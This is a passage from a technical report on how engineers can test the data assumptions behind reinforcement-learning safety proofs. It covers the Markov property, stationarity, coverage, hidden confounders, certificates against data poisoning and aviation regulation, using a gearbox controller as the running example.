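The guarantees in the last two sections depend on the data meeting conditions such as the Markov property or independent samples. Engineers can check these conditions offline, but some checks are much stronger than others.

| Assumption | Gearbox example | Strongest available check |
|---|---|---|
| Values in range, none missing | Speed is never negative | Read every record |
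| No impossible transitions | The gear changes by at most one per step | Read every pair of successive records |
| Independent runs | One drive does not influence the next | Statistical test |
| Markov property | Speed, rpm, gear and action suffice to predict the next state | Statistical test |
| Stable environment | The clutch works as well in week eight as in week one | Statistical test |
| Proximity | Similar readings lead to similar results | Search for a counterexample |
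| Smoothness | Results change without jumps or corners | None in general |

### Checks that only read the data

A program can check transitions in the same pass as the ranges of speed and rpm. For the gearbox, it looks for jumps of two or more gears. It should first check the timestamps for missing records, because if the only record in third gear is missing, two upshifts look like a jump from second gear to fourth.

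Comparing variables can reveal faults that range checks miss. Suppose that in third gear, with the clutch engaged, the engine turns at 150 rpm for each metre per second of vehicle speed. If the engine-speed and vehicle-speed sensors are both accurate to within 5%, the ratio of their raw readings must lie between about 136 and 166. A ratio of 180 means that a sensor is less accurate than assumed or that the clutch slipped. The check misses errors that change both readings by the same proportion.

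The same pass can reveal skewed, or lopsided, data. If 99 steps in 100 earn a reward of 1 and the other earns −100, the average reward is −0.01, although almost every step looks good. Skewed data can be correct, but methods that assume a bell curve, such as the t-test in quasi-Seldonian algorithms, need more of them.

### Why successive states are not independent

Two samples are independent if, for any sets of values $A$ and $B$,

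$$P(X_1 \in A,\ X_2 \in B) = P(X_1 \in A)\,P(X_2 \in B).$$

Suppose a car spends 10% of its time below 5 metres per second and 10% above 25. If successive speeds were independent, 1% of all steps would go from below 5 to above 25 in one second, which no car can do. Successive states also depend on each other in any other environment where actions affect later states. Without this dependence, only immediate rewards would matter, and the task would be a much simpler *bandit* problem.

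Theorems about reinforcement learning data therefore replace independence with the weaker assumptions that separate runs are independent of each other and that the Markov property holds within each run. Results for a few long runs usually also assume *geometric ergodicity*, which means the influence of the starting state shrinks at least as fast as $C\rho^t$ for some $\rho < 1$. For example, the earlier cruise controller halves its error every second, so less than 1% of the initial error remains after seven seconds. These assumptions can also fail, as when twenty drives on the same icy morning are not independent because they share the same road conditions.

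### Testing the Markov property

A statistical test of an assumption computes a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the assumption were true. Engineers reject the assumption if the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 0.05. This level limits the rate of *false alarms*, in which a test rejects a true assumption. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a false assumption. Power depends on the size of the violation and the amount of data.

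For a small table and a frozen policy, engineers can test the Markov property by comparing one-step and two-step transitions. Suppose the engine speed repeatedly cycles through high, high, normal, normal. From either state, the speed stays the same at the next step half of the time. If the Markov property held, an engine at high speed would also be at high speed two steps later half of the time, but in these data it never is. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses this comparison on states inferred from language models, and also compares how well models with one and two steps of memory fit the data.

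Continuous states rarely repeat exactly, so counting transitions does not work for them. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for this case, which checks whether adding earlier history to the current state and action improves the prediction of the next state.

Suppose a car is doing 20 metres per second in third gear and the controller picks "stay". Half of the recordings come from flat roads, where the car gains 0.5 metres per second every second, and half from climbs, where it loses 0.5. Given only the current state, the best prediction for both the previous and the next speed is 20. On flat roads, the previous speed is 0.5 below the prediction and the next is 0.5 above it, and on climbs the signs are reversed. The product of the two errors is −0.25 in both cases. If past and next speeds were unrelated given the current state, the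 product would average zero.

The test automates this comparison:

1. Divide the runs into groups and set one group aside.
2. On the other groups, train a forward model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a backward model that predicts the previous state and action.
3. On the group set aside, multiply the errors of the two models and average the products. Repeat with each group set aside in turn.
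4. Do the same for many functions of the states, and for longer gaps between the earlier and later state.
5. Reject the Markov property if the largest average exceeds the level that chance would produce in only 5% of cases.

For neighbouring steps, the property being tested is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(g(s_{t+1}) - \hat g(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\bigl(h(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) - \hat h(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0,$$

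where $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ are the two models' predictions. Shi and colleagues used 100 random pairs of functions $g$ and $h$, built from sines and cosines so that the test also notices history that changes the spread of the next state but not its average. If the Markov property holds, the expression is zero when either model is exact. Small errors in the two models therefore multiply, and two errors of 10% distort the result by only about 1%.

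The test assumes that a fixed policy collected the data and chose each action from the current state alone. The gearbox's training data don't meet this assumption, because its policy changed during training. Data from a fixed policy would still violate the Markov property, even on a flat road, because the controller rounds its readings. If a car gains 0.25 metres per second every second, its rounded speed stays the same for four seconds, so the time since the reading last changed helps predict when it will change again.

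### Choosing how much history to include

If the current reading is not enough, engineers can add earlier readings and actions to the state. They test a state with one reading, then two, then three, and stop at the first length that the test does not reject. The procedure chooses too long a history only if it rejects a sufficient length, which happens with a probability of at most about 5%. This limit does not apply to choosing too short a history, which happens when a test lacks the power to reject an insufficient length.

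*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025), a survey by the test's first author, applies the test to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The hourly observations are average blood glucose, food intake and exercise, and the action is one of four insulin levels. Returns closer to zero are better. The survey also reports a later test by Zhou and colleagues, which replaces the prediction models with generative networks.

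| Hours of history | p-value, Shi and colleagues | p-value, Zhou and colleagues | Estimated return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.23 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.85 |

Both tests select four hours at the 5% significance level, and four hours also gives the best return of any length up to ten hours. Shi considers this clear evidence that testing helps. The improvement over a single hour is large, but the case for exactly four hours is weaker. Eight hours does almost as well, and three hours does worse than two, which suggests that estimates from six patients are very noisy. The choice also depends on the significance level. At 1%, the test by Zhou and colleagues, which Shi considers more reliable, would not reject three hours.

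In simulated patients whose glucose depended on the last four hours, the original test's false alarm rate was close to the intended rate, and its power rose as the number of patients increased from 10 to 20.

Longer histories require much larger tables. A gearbox table indexed by four full readings and the three actions between them would have about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ rows. But if the history is too short to include something important, the learned policy may be poor and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

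### When no amount of history is enough

Sometimes the missing information is a hidden state that no fixed number of readings reveals completely. The standard example is the tiger problem. A tiger sits behind one of two doors, and the player can listen before opening one. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested, listening gives the wrong door 30% of the time. (The survey gives 15%.)

If the last sound came from the left, the next one will too with probability 0.58. The probability rises to 0.64 if the last two sounds came from the left, and to 0.67 if the last three did. It approaches 0.70 but never reaches it, so including one more sound in the history always improves the prediction a little. When there is a hidden state like this, a test of whether the history is long enough therefore keeps rejecting, however long the history. Each added sound improves the prediction less, which makes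 longer histories harder to reject.

Shi and colleagues simulated this with 20 rounds of listening per run. According to the survey, the test almost always rejected when it had at least 100 runs and the history covered at most seven readings. It was less reliable for longer histories, so an engineer with little data could easily conclude that eight readings were enough. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the rejection rate fell to about the expected false-alarm rate.

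Road slope in the gearbox data is a hidden state of this kind. But persistent rejections can have other causes. When data from cars with different engines are pooled, earlier readings help identify the car, whose identity is not part of the current state.

### A score for the size of the violation

A p-value does not measure how much history matters. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score between 0 and 1 instead. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two simpler linear models then try to predict the remaining error. One receives only the current step, and the other also receives the two steps before it. If their mean squared errors on new data are $E_M$ and $E_H$, the score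 is

$$\frac{E_M - E_H}{E_M},$$

with negative values set to zero. If history reduces the error from 2.0 to 1.5, the score is 0.25.

Mysore tested the score on 16 valid pairings of six simulated environments with three learning algorithms. Each pair had ten runs at each of six noise levels, for a total of 960 runs. The noise at each step carried over a fraction of the previous step's noise, from 0 to 0.9, so a higher fraction meant a stronger dependence on history. The score rose with this fraction in only seven of the 16 pairs, fell in eight and showed no significant trend in one. Mysore attributes the falls to the random forest, which learned the noise pattern itself in simple environments and left nothing for the second stage to detect.

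Noise during training significantly reduced the reward in 13 of the 16 pairs. But a carry-over of 0.9 also gives the noise about five times the variance of independent noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from dependence on history.

The score worked well under a trained policy when Mysore hid the two velocities in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. It rose from 0 to 0.42, and the policy's reward fell from 500 to 43. Adding the two previous observations restored the full 500. Under a random policy, hiding the velocities gave a score of only 0.002. The score also stayed near zero for random policies in the noise experiment, although those data contained the same correlated noise. These low scores are missed violations, though Mysore treats them as a sign that the score avoids false alarms. Data from random exploration can therefore hide a problem that appears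 once a trained policy takes over. The score has no proven false-alarm rate or power, and eight trends went in the wrong direction, so a low value is weak evidence that the Markov property holds.

### Changes over time

Most learning methods also assume *stationarity*, meaning that the same state and action have the same outcome probabilities and expected rewards throughout the data. This assumption fails if a clutch wears out during eight weeks of recording. Change detection has a long history outside reinforcement learning. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to classical methods such as Page's CUSUM, which accumulates evidence of a change as observations arrive.

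*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for whether the environment changed while data were being recorded. For each possible change date, the test estimates the optimal action values separately from the data before and after that date and measures the difference. It then compares the largest difference with what chance would produce in a stable environment. It skips dates near the start or end of the record, which would leave too little data on one side. To find the most recent change, engineers apply the test to longer and longer periods ending today until it detects one.

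In simulations, false alarms mostly stayed at the intended rate. They were too frequent when a period began exactly at a change, because the first few states still reflected the old conditions. Li and colleagues corrected this by starting the period five steps later. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones.

They also applied the test to messages that encouraged medical interns to be more active. The study randomly decided each week whether to send an intern such messages. Policies learned from the first 22 weeks had to work in the last four:

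| Specialty | Changes found | Steps per day gained by using only data after the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | At least one | About 130 to 170 |
| Paediatrics | Probably two | About −40 to −110 |
| Family practice | None | 0 |

In paediatrics, conditions after the second change resembled those before the first, so discarding the older data made the policy worse. Finding a change therefore does not prove that the earlier data are useless.

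The test checks only for changes in the optimal values. If an ageing engine revs higher after a downshift but the reward stays the same, the test finds nothing, even though the proof of R3 may no longer hold. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that a changed component can also leave a policy's runs exactly as they were. For example, if the recorded policy never shifts down from fifth gear, the data can't show a fault in that shift. *DARLING* (2026) deals with this during operation by regularly choosing actions at random and keeping a separate history for each state and action, which engineers with a fixed dataset cannot do.

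### Testing whether an MDP is linear

Large problems often need a further assumption about structure. In a *linear MDP*, a known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ determines both the transition probabilities and the expected rewards:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu(s'), \qquad r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta.$$

With a single feature that always equals 1, every state and action would lead to the same distribution of next states. More features allow these distributions to differ more. For the gearbox, seven features would reduce 33.8 million transition probabilities to 23,485 numbers, so learning would need much less data if the assumption were true.

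*Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tests the transition part of this assumption as the data arrive. After each step, the method finds the linear model that best fits the observed transitions and calculates how badly it still fits. If the misfit passes a threshold, the test stops and rejects linearity. The threshold rises with the amount of data, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, however often engineers check the result. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every new batch of data would not keep that probability below 5%.

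The test was run on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The experiment divided positions and velocities into 64 cells and used three actions and a false-alarm limit of 1%. The test rejected linearity with three, five and seven features, and did so fastest with three. The features were crude because they depended only on each state-action pair's place in a numbered list. The false-alarm guarantee also requires a finite chain with the Markov property. Dividing continuous positions into cells can break that property, as rounding does in the gearbox.

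The threshold makes the test slow for large tables. For a table with $m$ state-action pairs, the threshold is always above $m(m-1)$, which is about 101 million for the gearbox. Even if every one-second step added one unit of evidence, the test would take over three years to reach the threshold. In a separate experiment with artificial chains, the average stopping time roughly quadrupled each time the number of states doubled, from 666 steps for 32 states to 9,701 for 128.

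If the MDP is linear, the test will probably run forever, and it never confirms that the MDP is linear. Sethi and colleagues also describe a two-sided version that can decide for either of two separate sets of models. Engineers could use it to distinguish a linear MDP from one that is at least a stated distance from linear, but not from a slightly nonlinear one.

### Similar inputs and smooth functions

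The memorandum's gearbox data must also satisfy proximity and smoothness. To test proximity, engineers first have to define which inputs count as similar, for instance by deciding what difference in rpm counts as much as a difference of one metre per second. They can then search for pairs of similar inputs with very different outputs. One such pair refutes the assumption if the outputs are exact, but if they are noisy, engineers need repeated measurements to rule out chance. The memorandum's remaining data assumption, that nobody tampers with the data, needs different checks.

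The gearbox may violate the proximity assumption by design. With the earlier ratio of 1.5, a downshift at 3,990 rpm takes the engine to 5,985 rpm, while one at 4,010 rpm takes it to 6,015. If the penalty for damage starts at 6,000 rpm, these almost identical inputs produce very different rewards. Proximity may still hold for engine speed, so engineers should specify which output the assumption covers.

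Van Wesel and Goodloe define a smooth function as one that has derivatives of all orders everywhere. A finite set of exact measurements can neither refute nor prove smoothness, because both smooth functions and functions with jumps can pass through any finite number of points with different inputs. *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints* (2026) contrasts smoothness, which is generally not testable, with the Markov property, which is. Engineers can make the smoothness assumption testable by adding a numerical limit, such as a maximum slope. Two measurements can then show that the function exceeds the limit, but measurements within the limit don't prove that the function stays within it between points.

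### Why a pass does not prove the assumption

A test that finds no violation may have too little power to detect one. Suppose half of all datasets violate the Markov property, and a test has 60% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Of 100 datasets, about 48 of the 50 that satisfy the property would pass, along with 20 of the 50 that violate it. Almost 30% of the datasets that pass would therefore violate the property. Engineers can estimate the power in advance by simulating a violation large enough to matter and counting how often the test detects it.

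Shi notes that the forward-backward test misses some violations, and more data does not help it detect them. For example, suppose a sequence repeatedly records two new coin tosses as 0 or 1, followed by a 1 if they differed or a 0 if they matched. Every third value is determined by the two before it, but any two values are independent of each other. The average product of errors is therefore zero for every function and every gap, so the test cannot detect the violation.

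A test can also reject the Markov assumption when it holds. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that any test with the power to detect some violation must raise false alarms more often than intended on some data that satisfy the assumption. This happens when the current state is related to both past and future in a way too complicated for the models to learn from the available data. Their prediction errors are then correlated, which looks like memory. The Markov test's false-alarm guarantees therefore rely on the models predicting well enough.

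For a safety proof, the size of the violation matters more than whether one exists. An error of $10^{-8}$ per step can add up to the gearbox's entire failure limit over a 1,000-step drive. If a dangerous event depended on earlier steps and occurred with that probability at each step, 100 million recorded steps would still have a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

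## Whether the data cover what the policy will meet, and whether they can be trusted

*Coverage* is how well a dataset includes the states and actions that the learned policy will meet. A dataset can satisfy the Markov property and still contain nothing about the situations a new policy will create. For example, if the recorded drivers always shifted up at 3,000 rpm, the log has no data on 5,500 rpm, which a policy that stays in gear longer will soon reach.

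### A number for coverage

Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that policy $\pi$ spends on taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the records that contain this pair. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, also known as the *concentrability coefficient*, as the smallest number for which

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

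In other words, it is the largest ratio in a table like this one:

| State and action | Share of new policy's steps | Share of records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third gear, 3,000 rpm, stay | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Third gear, 4,500 rpm, shift up | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| Second gear, 5,500 rpm, shift up | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 200 |

If these pairs include the worst one, the coefficient is 200. A million records then contain 25 examples of the upshift at 5,500 rpm, while a million steps of the new policy would contain 5,000. The coefficient cannot be below 1, because both columns of shares add up to 100% over all pairs. If it equals 1 for the best possible policy, the recorded driver was already following that policy, and Chen and colleagues note that imitating the driver may be enough.

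The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the coefficient, so a coefficient of 200 takes 200 times as much data as a coefficient of 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives $SH^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$, leaving out constants, as the number of samples that is enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $C^*$ is the best policy's coefficient. If the data lack a pair that the best policy uses, the coefficient is infinite and, according to the survey, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

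That is a worst-case result. A policy that meets the missing pair once in 10,000 steps may lose very little reward by acting badly there, but the same mistakes can easily push its failure rate above a safety limit of $10^{-5}$.

Older theorems require a bound on the coefficient of every policy, not just the best one. One possible gearbox policy shifts down at 5,500 rpm whenever it can, so data that met this condition would have to include many records of over-revved engines.

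### Why nobody can simply calculate it

Rare events can be missing even from large datasets. If an event has probability 0.0001 per record, 10,000 independent records have a 37% chance of containing no example of it. About 30,000 are needed for a 95% chance of at least one example, and one example is weak evidence of what usually follows. Dependence between records makes this worse. If the event is equally frequent overall but comes in bursts of ten records, such as ten seconds on a patch of ice, 10,000 records contain a tenth of a burst on average, and the chance of missing the event rises to about 90%.

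The other half of the ratio, how often the policy visits a state, is also uncertain. It depends on the environment, and before deployment engineers can only estimate it from a model or simulator. If they built the model from the same records, and those records contain no ice, the model will predict that the new policy never meets any, and the gap will not show up in the calculation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the coefficient cannot be calculated exactly from data, because it usually refers to the best policy, which nobody knows.

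The survey lists substitutes, among them the *effective sample size*. It is calculated from the importance-sampling weights $w_i$ of the recorded runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose 999 of 1,000 recorded drives have weight 1 and one has weight 357. The effective sample size is $1{,}356^2/128{,}448$, or about 14, because one drive has far more weight than any other. A low value is a clear warning that the estimate depends too heavily on a few drives, but a high value does not rule out gaps in the data, because the calculation includes only recorded drives.

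If the policy is frozen, engineers can check one part of coverage exactly. For each recorded state, they look up the action the policy would take and count how often the log contains that action in that state. This finds actions that nobody tried in familiar states, but not the unfamiliar states those actions lead to.

Theorems often assume that the data cover what the policy will meet. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025), for example, assumes both that the coverage coefficient has an upper limit and that the user knows that limit.

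### Learning a good policy and knowing that it is good

Even when the data cover the best policy well, engineers may be unable to tell that they have found it. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm *verifiable* if, for every problem in a stated class, the policy it returns when it stops is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. In *unverifiable* learning, the policies are that good from some point on, but the algorithm cannot determine when it has reached that point.

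Their example is a bandit problem with $A$ arms (actions). Arm 1 has an average reward of 1, and each of the others has an average reward of $1-3\varepsilon$. The dataset contains many samples from arm 1 and none from the rest. A *pessimistic* algorithm lowers its estimate of each arm's reward by a margin that is larger when there are fewer data for that arm, so it correctly picks arm 1.

But the data would look the same if arm 2 paid $1+3\varepsilon$, and then arm 1 would be the wrong answer. To exclude this, a verifiable algorithm needs on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples from every other arm. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 300 samples per arm, or 2,700 for ten arms, leaving out constants. (The example needs rewards that can exceed 1. Elsewhere in the paper rewards lie between 0 and 1, and under that limit no arm could beat an average of 1.)

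Verification therefore requires data about the alternatives as well. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove a sufficient condition for linear MDPs. For a table, its main part requires that at each step of a run, and for every policy $\pi$ in a set large enough to contain a near-optimal one,

$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2}{N(s,a)} \le \frac{\max(V^*-V^\pi,\ \varepsilon)^2}{\beta}.$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of the pair at that step, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain it there, $V^*-V^\pi$ is how much worse $\pi$ is than the best policy, and $\beta$ depends on the size of the problem and on $\delta$. The data must cover bad policies too, but much less than policies close to the best. In the bandit problem, the condition reduces to a minimum count for each arm, $\beta/\max(\text{gap},\varepsilon)^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an arm 0.1 worse than the best needs $100\beta$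 samples, and one 0.5 worse needs $4\beta$.

The theorem also sets a minimum count for every pair, which Wagenmaker and Pacchiano believe is an artefact of their proof. The theorem is far too demanding to use as a checklist, since $\beta$ is about a trillion before logarithmic factors for the gearbox table and 40-step runs. It is more useful as a guide to what kind of data to collect.

Collecting a little more data where the log lacks it can help a lot. In another of their examples, a run leads to one of two states. The log has enough data to identify the best action in the first state, where the actions are hard to tell apart. In the second state, it contains only one of three actions, though a few tries of each would be enough to find the best. Neither the log alone nor fresh exploration alone is efficient. An algorithm that explores only what the log lacks needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8/5}$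 new runs instead of $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

They also consider an engineer who already has a policy and wants to check it. It is easier to show that a policy is far from optimal than to confirm that it is good, because a rough estimate is enough to detect a large gap from the optimum.

All of this applies to showing that a policy is optimal. An engineer who only wants to show that a policy causes little harm, or does better than the current one, doesn't have to rule out every other policy. The confidence tests on a candidate policy need data relevant to that candidate and, when comparing it with the current policy, data relevant to the current policy too.

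### Causes that nobody recorded

Data can cover every action in every recorded state and still mislead if whoever chose the actions knew something missing from the log. In the diabetes data that Shi analysed, the state was blood glucose, food and exercise. An infection also raises blood glucose, and a patient who feels one coming may take more insulin.

Suppose 200 cases have the same recorded state, and half of the patients have an infection that nobody wrote down. The table shows how many had normal glucose a few hours later:

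| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| With infection | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Without infection | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| What the log contains | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The high dose is better by 10 percentage points for both kinds of patient. In the log it looks worse by 20 points, because the patients who took it were mostly ill. A learner given only the last row will choose the low dose.

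No test on the log alone can rule this out. The same numbers would appear if there were no infections and the low dose really were better, so more records would only make the wrong answer more precise. A test of the Markov property might detect a lasting infection, but it would miss a cause that starts and ends within the hour.

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Half of these patients took the high dose, so the recorded odds are 1. Suppose unrecorded causes can multiply or divide a patient's odds by at most $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden influence, and the low dose is better. The conclusion first fails at $\Gamma = 5/3$, where the following explanation becomes possible:

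- 80 patients do badly on either dose. Of these, 50 took the high dose and 30 the low one, which gives odds of 5/3.
- 120 patients do well on either dose. Of these, 50 took the high dose and 70 the low one.

This produces exactly the same log, even though the dose makes no difference. If the hidden cause were stronger than this, the high dose could be better. The odds in the infection example were 4, well above that threshold.

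Judging whether 5/3 is large takes medical knowledge. If something recorded, such as a large meal, triples the odds of a high dose, it would be rash to assume that nothing unrecorded could raise them by two-thirds. The uncertainty grows with the number of doses, because the factor of 5/3 applies to each one. Over ten doses it can compound to about 165, and the range of possible results may become too wide to be useful.

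The surest remedy is to control how the data are generated. If a computer assigns doses at random, as one did with messages in the study of medical interns, a hidden infection can't influence the choice of dose. Logs from an automatic gearbox are similarly safer than logs from human drivers. A driver sees a hill ahead and shifts down before the car slows, so an algorithm trained on the log may treat the downshift as the cause of the lost speed. A controller that acts only on recorded readings can't respond to a hill that is missing from the log.

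### Certificates against poisoned data

Another of the memorandum's gearbox assumptions is that no adversary interferes with the data. Someone who can alter the training data could *poison* them by inserting drives in which a harmful shift earns a high reward. A careful attacker would keep every value in range, so checks on individual records would not detect the poisoning.

A certificate limits the damage without finding the altered records. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, developed the first practical certificates for policies trained on recorded runs. If $\pi_D$ is the policy that an algorithm learns from dataset $D$, a certificate for state $s$ with limit $K$ states that

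$$\pi_{D'}(s) = \pi_D(s) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ that differs from } D \text{ by at most } K \text{ runs.}$$

Adding or removing a run counts as one difference, and replacing a run counts as two. Engineers don't need the clean data. If an attacker introduced at most $K$ differences, the clean dataset is one of the possible $D'$, so the policy takes the same action in $s$ as it would have without the attack.

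COPA obtains such certificates by partitioning and voting:

1. Assign each run to one of $u$ groups, using a formula that depends only on the run itself.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, let these policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.
4. Compare the winner's lead over the runner-up with $2K$. If the lead is larger, the action is certified.

The first step assigns runs to groups with a formula that ignores their position in the file, so adding or removing a run affects only one group. If the formula used position, one deletion could shift all later runs into different groups. The factor of 2 arises because a corrupted policy can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two.

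Suppose 50 gearbox policies cast 34 votes for "stay", 12 for "up" and 4 for "down". "Stay" leads "up" by 22 votes, so it is certain to win after any 10 differences (10 runs added or removed, or 5 replaced). For R1, engineers can calculate the winner's lead over "down" in each of the 671 first-gear rows. The smallest lead gives a value of $K$ for the whole rule.

Wu and colleagues also tried pooling votes over several recent states, because in some states the top action leads by only a few votes, and the right action often stays the same for a while. This helped in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, but often didn't help in Breakout or a highway-driving task, where good actions change more quickly.

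*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) notes that voting can be certified to tolerate changes to at most half as many items as there are groups, however large the dataset. It cites earlier work in which an image classifier with 1,000 groups kept a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels. But adding groups leaves less data in each. With 281 groups, a small network of scientific papers had an average of four labelled papers per group, too few to cover all seven categories.

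*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) relaxes this limit by also calculating how many changed labels each voter can withstand. In the example above, an attacker has to corrupt at least 11 voters. If corrupting each one takes at least three changed labels, the attacker has to change at least 33. This approach gave stronger certificates with far fewer groups, but the exact method covers only changed labels and very wide networks, and the experiments tested classifiers, not policies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting certificates to generated text.

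### Noise instead of groups

For reinforcement learning, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the groups with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. The method trains 50 policies with different noise and certifies an action from the policies' votes.

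The method also bounds total reward. Suppose the permitted changes to the data can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^c$, plus a small amount $\eta$. If the policy's expected reward is $J$ and the largest possible reward is $b$, the expected reward after poisoning is at least

$$e^{-c}(J - b\,\eta).$$

With $c = 0.69$ and a negligible $\eta$, half of the reward is safe.

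More noise gives stronger certificates but worse policies. These results are for one learning algorithm, DQN, and count altered runs:

| Game (recorded runs) | Training | Average reward on clean data | Average number of changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (976) | No protection | 20.1 | – |
| | COPA, 50 groups | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
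| Breakout (3,648) | No protection | 385.4 | – |
| | COPA, 50 groups | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At about the same reward, the noise-based method is much better than COPA in Freeway but only slightly better in Breakout, where 7.6 runs are about 0.2% of the data. Unlike COPA's certificates, the noise-based ones hold only with high probability, because they rely on a sample of 50 policies.

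In their most prominent result, Liu and colleagues certify that reward falls by less than half when up to 7.17% of the Freeway data, or 2.05% of the Breakout data, are poisoned. They give COPA's figures as 0.008% and 0.0075%, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Of 976 runs, 0.008% is less than a tenth of one run, so COPA's figure must refer to a larger dataset or a different unit. The two methods also certify different things. COPA searches through every course a run could take, so it requires an environment without randomness and was limited to 400 steps of Freeway instead of the usual 2,000. Liu and colleagues' noise-based bound covers expected reward over full-length runs, with or without randomness.

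Neither kind of certificate shows that an action is right. If training on the clean data would have made the gearbox shift down in first gear, a certificate guarantees that it still does so after an attack. Engineers also have to justify $K$ with evidence from outside the data. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on the guarantee if an attacker could change many runs or the training program. Allowing for ten altered drives may be generous when 1,000 owners each upload one, but not when a single supplier's software processes them all.

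### What aviation authorities require of data

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) explains that EASA, the aviation regulator, expects developers to define an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the AI component has to work, and to manage their data accordingly. A dataset is *complete* if it covers this whole domain, and *representative* if conditions occur in it about as often as they will in operation. The paper adds that EASA specifies properties of the domain but no format or method for describing it.

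EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year project, proposes a grid for selecting methods to assess the data's completeness, representativeness and unusual "corner" cases. The process it follows also includes independent verification of the data.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Dividing the gearbox's domain into eight bands of slope, seven of temperature and five gears gives 280 combinations. If extreme cold on the steepest slope in second gear makes up 0.0001 of all driving, a representative set of 10,000 independent records has a 37% chance of not including it. Engineers have to record that combination deliberately, which makes the data more complete but less representative.

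In reinforcement learning, the policy affects some of the conditions it meets, which these definitions don't address. It affects engine speed, for example, but not the weather. Records that represent the old policy's driving perfectly may therefore be a poor match for the new policy's driving, which is why the coverage coefficient compares the data with a particular policy's visits. The domain also describes conditions but not actions, so a dataset could be complete even if it contained no downshifts.

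Current rules mostly do not cover this problem yet. EASA's proposed AI specifications, dated 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), exclude reinforcement learning for now. EASA's 2026 draft concept paper includes it, along with "advanced automation" that may operate with no human user present, but the paper is only guidance.

ED-324, the industry standard for certifying machine learning in aircraft, is narrower. Its first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, according to The Air Current. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European working group writing the standard with the engineering body SAE, still lists it as a draft, due by the end of 2026. The group also plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, targeted for 30 June 2027.

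## What the checks can show for language models trained by reinforcement learning

Aviation regulators can ask developers for an operational design domain because an aircraft controller has a limited job. A *language model*, a neural network that continues a text, can receive almost any text as input. Developers first train it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that solve problems or complete tasks. These models are now the most widely used systems trained by reinforcement learning.

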